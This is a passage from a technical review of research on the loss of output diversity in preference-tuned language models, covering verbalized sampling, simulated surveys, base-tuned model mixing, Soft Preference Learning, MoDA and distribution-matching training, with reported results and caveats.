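The variety from Verbalized Sampling seems to come mostly from asking for many answers at once, and the probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with asking for a plain list, on questions that have many valid answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o's plain lists covered 92.8% of the possible answers. Adding probabilities to the same prompt lowered this to 87.2%, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, adding probabilities raised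 coverage from 92.4% to 93.8%, while the original prompt reached 89.3%.

*Gacha Decoding* (2026) also has the model list distinct options, but the surrounding program uses random numbers to choose which one the model develops. The paper reports that this strongly outperformed earlier methods, and argues that it will improve as models get better at following instructions. The method suits brainstorming, where any good option will do. A survey also needs the right frequencies, and an even choice among four listed opinions would give each one 25% of the respondents, however common it is in the real population.

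When a model lists five answers, each one depends on those before it, so they are not five independent samples. The model may avoid repeating an answer that separate samples would have given every time. Voting relies on how often the model reaches each answer independently, and counting listed answers as votes would lose that information. A list of different approaches to a hard problem could help best-of-n, but the reported gains are in variety rather than in the number of problems solved.

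### Describing a population instead of sampling it

Stated probabilities are more directly useful in simulated surveys, because the researcher often wants only the overall distribution of answers. Jang, Kim and Lee compared two ways of getting this distribution from GPT-4o, using 100 Pew survey questions with five-point scales. In the usual method, the model answered each question as 100 different personas. In the other, they used a single prompt to ask the model what percentage of the population would choose each option.

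They measured error by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of answer shares. It equals the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the two sets to match. If the true split is 70/30 and every simulated respondent picks the first option, the distance is 0.30.

Asking the model for a single description of the population halved the average distance from the real answers, from 0.46 with 100 persona calls to 0.22 with one call. Giving the personas the same demographic details as each question's real respondents did not help. Even on the 25 questions where the model's descriptions were worst, they were closer to the human results than the personas' answers were (0.34 against 0.49).

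The personas failed largely because each one gave a fixed answer. When Jang and colleagues asked the same persona the same question 50 times, all 50 answers were the same in 57% of cases. The problem also affects tasks that don't involve opinions. When GPT-4o was told to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

These researchers also tested whether the failure comes from tuning. They gave base and tuned models five target distributions, such as a fair coin, and drew 200 answers for each. The table shows OLMo 2's average distance from the targets after each training stage.

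| Stage | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After verifiable rewards | 0.442 |

DPO and supervised fine-tuning worsened sampling about equally. A Mistral model whose developers describe supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF also got worse, from 0.20 to 0.45. Preference tuning is therefore one of several causes. The base models were not reliable samplers either, and all of them failed on the two targets with five unequal options.

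A description can't replace individual respondents, because it doesn't show whether the people who support a tax also distrust the government unless the researcher asks about that combination. Its accuracy may also depend on how well the training text covered the population, and Jang and colleagues warn that nobody can check that accuracy in advance for a group that has no survey data.

For studies that need one answer per persona, they propose randomly varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona description in each call. This cut the error by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36, with no extra calls. Random noise could have produced some of that gain, since almost any spread is better than a fixed answer. But noise alone would not explain why the gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, with the correlation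 rising from 0.57 to 0.68. Both methods improved the pooled result, but describing the population improved it more.

### Combining a base model with its tuned version

A base model usually offers more varied continuations, and its tuned version writes better answers. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that switches between the two models within a single answer. In the best version, the tuned model writes the punctuation and formatting. The base model writes each other word when it is uncertain, meaning its top choice has a probability below a set threshold, and the tuned model writes the rest. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the answer.

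They tested this mainly on Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with prompts for conversation, creative writing and open-ended requests. To compare methods, they plotted variety against quality at many settings and measured the area under each curve. Averaged over the tasks and measures, the area was 0.403 for the combined model, 0.261 for the best earlier method and 0.186 for the tuned model at different temperatures.

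Four human judges also preferred the combined model's output to the tuned model's. On one set of open-ended prompts, they found it more varied 79% of the time and rated its quality at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the tuned model's.

Mixing a base model with a tuned one seems to matter more than the rule for switching between them. On the measures of meaning, choosing a model at random scored 0.409, compared with 0.452 for the best rule and 0.397 for a rule that used only the base model's uncertainty. Combining two tuned models in the same way brought almost no benefit.

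*Mind the Gap* (2025) combines base and tuned models differently, by pulling the tuned model's word choices towards the base model's while keeping only words that are plausible under the tuned model. It reports significant but modest gains in variety for most of the models tested, though variety in wording fell for Llama 3.1 8B.

On grade-school math, Wang and colleagues' combined model produced more variety at similar accuracy, but they did not test whether voting or best-of-n then solved more problems. The closest evidence is the earlier hybrid of a base model and a model trained with verifiable rewards. It suggests that combining models can improve best-of-n, although its training did not include preference tuning. Any such method requires running two models, and users of commercial systems seldom have access to the base version. Wang and colleagues' model also tended to end answers too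 early when they pushed it towards more variety.

### Separating variety from closeness to the starting model

Methods that change training can address the loss at its source. In RLHF, β sets both the pull towards the starting model and the spread of answers. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each its own weight. It maximizes

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy.

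Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. Cross-entropy is high when the model gives answers that were unlikely under the starting model. KL divergence equals cross-entropy minus entropy, so setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. Raising α increases variety without strengthening the pull towards the starting model.

With two possible answers, each one's probability in the best solution is proportional to

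(starting probability)^(β/α) × (share of raters who prefer it)^(1/α).

In the earlier example, 80% of raters preferred answer A, and β was 0.1. The table shows what happens as α grows.

| Entropy weight α | Odds of A to B, even start | Share of A, even start | Share of A if it started at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | 99% |
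| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 86% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 72% |

At α = 1, the model matches the raters' split if it started out even. If it started far from even, some of that imbalance remains, as the last column shows.

Even a small change in α could matter for best-of-n. In the hypothetical geometry problem, ten attempts after ordinary RLHF had a 16% chance of including the coordinate approach that works. With α at 0.2, 11.6% of attempts use coordinates, and the chance that at least one of ten does rises to 71%.

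The result is equivalent to the ideal DPO model with the probability of each complete answer raised to the power β/α. This works like a temperature of α/β for whole answers, so the most likely answer stays the most likely. Slocum and colleagues credit this for the better text they get at high temperature settings.

That can't be the full explanation. In the temperature example at the start of this section, the probabilities of the sensible and senseless options didn't depend on what came before them, so both kinds of temperature would produce the same amount of nonsense. The advantage may come instead from the training data. Soft Preference Learning trains the model on pairs of readable answers, which does little directly to make nonsense more likely.

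To test best-of-n, Slocum and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and trained versions of it with DPO and with Soft Preference Learning on the same preference data. They then drew 128 solutions to each of 200 GSM8K and 200 MATH problems. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning with 128 attempts beat standard DPO by 10 points and DPO sampled at a higher temperature by 4 points. It needed 84 attempts to match standard DPO's score with 128.

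This is the most direct evidence that a change to preference tuning can improve a pooled result, but the gain may rest on few problems. Slocum and colleagues counted a GSM8K problem as hard only if another Mistral model needed more than 64 attempts to solve it, and only some of the 200 problems met that standard. The figures also appear to assume a perfect checker. If a reward model chose the answer instead, some of the extra variety could be bad answers that it scores too highly.

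The comparison with DPO also doesn't show whether the new method kept all the coverage the model had before preference tuning. The method requires another round of preference tuning and a search for a good value of α. If α is too large, the quality of single answers falls, partly because some disagreement among raters is noise.

The researchers did not test voting. Flattening the probabilities of complete answers would help a large vote mainly where many less likely derivations lead to the correct answer. Their multiple-choice results are more relevant to surveys, because the model's probabilities for the options became better calibrated than before preference tuning. But those questions had right answers, and matching a model's confidence to its accuracy is different from matching the spread of opinion in a population.

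### Rewarding difference among good answers

A more direct approach is to reward a model for giving answers that differ. The model may then learn to produce strange or irrelevant answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a method that rewards difference only among answers that pass a quality test.

During training, the model answers each prompt six times, with the instruction "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. A reward model scores all six answers. An answer can earn a reward for variety only if its score passes a threshold based on five answers from the original model. That reward depends on how far the answer's meaning is from the nearest of the other five role answers, so two similar answers both earn less. The model is also penalized for excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role. After training, users include the role numbers only when they want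 variety.

The main test of MoDA trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 10,000 prompts, using four graphics processors. With reasoning switched off, the model's semantic diversity on new open-ended prompts rose from 0.132 to 0.482. DivPO, a version of DPO that favors rare good answers over common bad ones, reached 0.274. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the MoDA model gave 40 different shades, compared with the original's 18.

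With reasoning switched off, MoDA raised average accuracy on seven standard tests from 62.9% to 73.2%, but about five-sixths of that gain came from two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. The original model scored far lower on both without reasoning than with it (22% against 65% on TruthfulQA), so MoDA may mostly have fixed a problem with how the model answered. With reasoning switched on, the average rose by only one point, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90.3% to 83.9%.

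Some of the added variety also looks like worse answers. When the researchers asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The six MoDA roles named that book, *The Great Gatsby*, *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The last four fit the request less well, and all have "night" in the title, which suggests that the roles still share a habit. The quality bar may be too low to exclude such answers, because it is set at the lowest score among the original model's five answers plus only a fraction of the spread in scores.

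The quality test is still essential. Rewarding variety alone produced the most varied answers of any version, but the model's accuracy collapsed when it used the roles. Adding role numbers to the original model's prompt without training gave much less variety than MoDA.

MoDA had the best average pass@5 and pass@10 of the methods compared. This is some evidence that it helps best-of-n, but MoDA's single answers were also the most accurate, so the extra variety may not be the reason. The study did not test majority voting, forecasts or surveys.

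A related method, *PRISM* (2026; unrelated to the prompt set of the same name), trains a control that users can adjust to get different samples. Applying it before reinforcement learning on math and code left the model's answers more varied than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did. This is meant to give reinforcement learning more kinds of solution to learn from, which could also raise coverage later.

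### Training a model to sample the distribution it states

For simulated respondents, more variety is not enough, because each answer has to appear with the right frequency. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, train a model for exactly this. The prompt states a distribution, the model draws from it 64 times, and each draw receives a reward of

2 × (target share of its answer − share of that answer among the other draws).

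Suppose the target is 70% yes and 30% no, but 95% of the other draws are yes. Another yes then gets a reward of −0.5, and a no gets +0.5. As the shares approach the target, the rewards approach zero. Each draw needs its own reward because the training algorithm used here subtracts the group's average reward from each draw's reward. If the whole group shared a single score, every result would be zero and the model would have nothing to learn from.

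The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small tuned model, and tested it on 100 targets from kinds of distribution that were not included in the training. They measured total variation distance and subtracted the error that a perfect sampler would have by chance.

| Method | Median remaining error | General knowledge test | Instruction-following test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
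| Verbalized Sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the exact probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| New reward | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The new reward reduced the error by 36% with little effect on the other tests, and a training run took about one hour on one graphics processor. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model's probability of heads fell from 68% to 4%, still eight times the correct value.

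Verbalized Sampling did poorly here because the small model also wrote down the wrong probabilities. GPT-4o did much better in the study by Jang, Kim and Lee, where the distributions it described were within 0.03 of simple targets on average. But those prompts gave the target, so much of the task was to repeat it. The Pew questions are a better guide to how well the method works in practice because the model had to supply the percentages itself.

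Arabi and colleagues also trained the model on colored balls drawn from an urn and on national answers to opinion questions. Training removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of both kinds, and 61% to 72% on a task the model had not seen, about the book preferences of demographic groups. This version of the model lost 2.1 points on the general knowledge test.

Simulated answers clearly improved in these results, but in most of the tests the prompt already contained the distribution. A researcher who has those percentages can sample from them with a few lines of code instead of a language model. The more useful tests left the percentages out, so the model had to infer them from details such as the respondent's country. Training removed 56% to 69% of the error in those tests. The study did not test whether one respondent's answers to different questions fit together, and simulated surveys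 often fail at this even after fine-tuning on human answers.

### Changing the examples used in fine-tuning

If supervised fine-tuning has already narrowed a model, a better form of preference tuning may come too late. Verine and colleagues propose changing how supervised training weights its examples. Several existing methods give more weight to text to which the model already assigns high probability, which improves quality but neglects rarer good text. Their alternatives favor coverage, and the user can lower the temperature when quality matters more. In most of their experiments, the new weighting increased coverage, and sometimes it gave a better trade-off between coverage and quality than ordinary training with an adjusted temperature. The new weighting addresses the cause of the temperature problem, but these results don't establish a benefit for any of the four pooling techniques.

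Karouzos and colleagues propose changing the training examples by collecting answers from many teacher models with different training. They infer this from the Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters, where the line that learned from two teachers lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning. They did not test the proposal by training a model on answers from more teachers, so they have no measured gain to weigh against the extra work of generating and checking the data.

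The results give reason to doubt that broader training data preserves variety. The model line trained on data from more sources had more variety after supervised fine-tuning but slightly less at the end of training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that broader data may slow the loss without changing the final level, and that the training method probably has to change too. Among other things, they suggest removing the KL penalty, as in the RL-Zero models. That may suit verifiable rewards, but in preference tuning the penalty is the part of the objective that limits the loss of variety.

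Adding teacher models would also help less if they resemble each other. Tuned models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so ten of them may give the same wrong answer in different words. A student model trained on all ten could then write more varied text, yet voting over its answers could still pick the wrong one on the same questions.
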